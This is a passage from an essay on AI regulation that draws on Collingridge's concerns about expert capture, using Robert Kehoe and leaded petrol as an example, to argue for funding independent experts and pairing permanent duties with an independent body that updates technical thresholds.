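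Amir wants governments to write the rules before geopolitical rivalry determines them. But haste favours whoever already has a draft, and in late 2026 that is often an AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI have detailed proposals, many of the specialists and most of the data. A legislature in a hurry may adopt a company's definitions because it has no time to write its own, and those definitions can then determine for years which models count as dangerous and whose tests count as evidence.

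Collingridge worried about this kind of expertise. According to Genus and Stirling, he complained that some interests can pay for far more experts than others, that a few authorities can dominate a field, and that official secrecy protects their claims from criticism. His example was Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Kehoe was also a medical adviser to the company that sold the lead additive for petrol. The United States didn't ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

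Waiting might not have helped with Kehoe, whose influence lasted as long as it did partly because few independent researchers had the money and data to challenge him. A legislature that only postpones its AI law may find in five years that the companies still have nearly all the experts. It could use the time better by funding its own experts and giving outside researchers access to models and to the companies' incident reports.

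An expiry date is the usual protection against a bad early rule, but it is risky here. If a rule lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, a company that has become much stronger by then only has to block the renewal. A rule that continues by default avoids this danger but keeps any mistakes in force. Legislators could combine the two approaches by making the basic duty permanent, such as admitting inspectors, while an independent body updates the technical thresholds every year. Companies could give evidence to that body but should not be able to veto its decisions.
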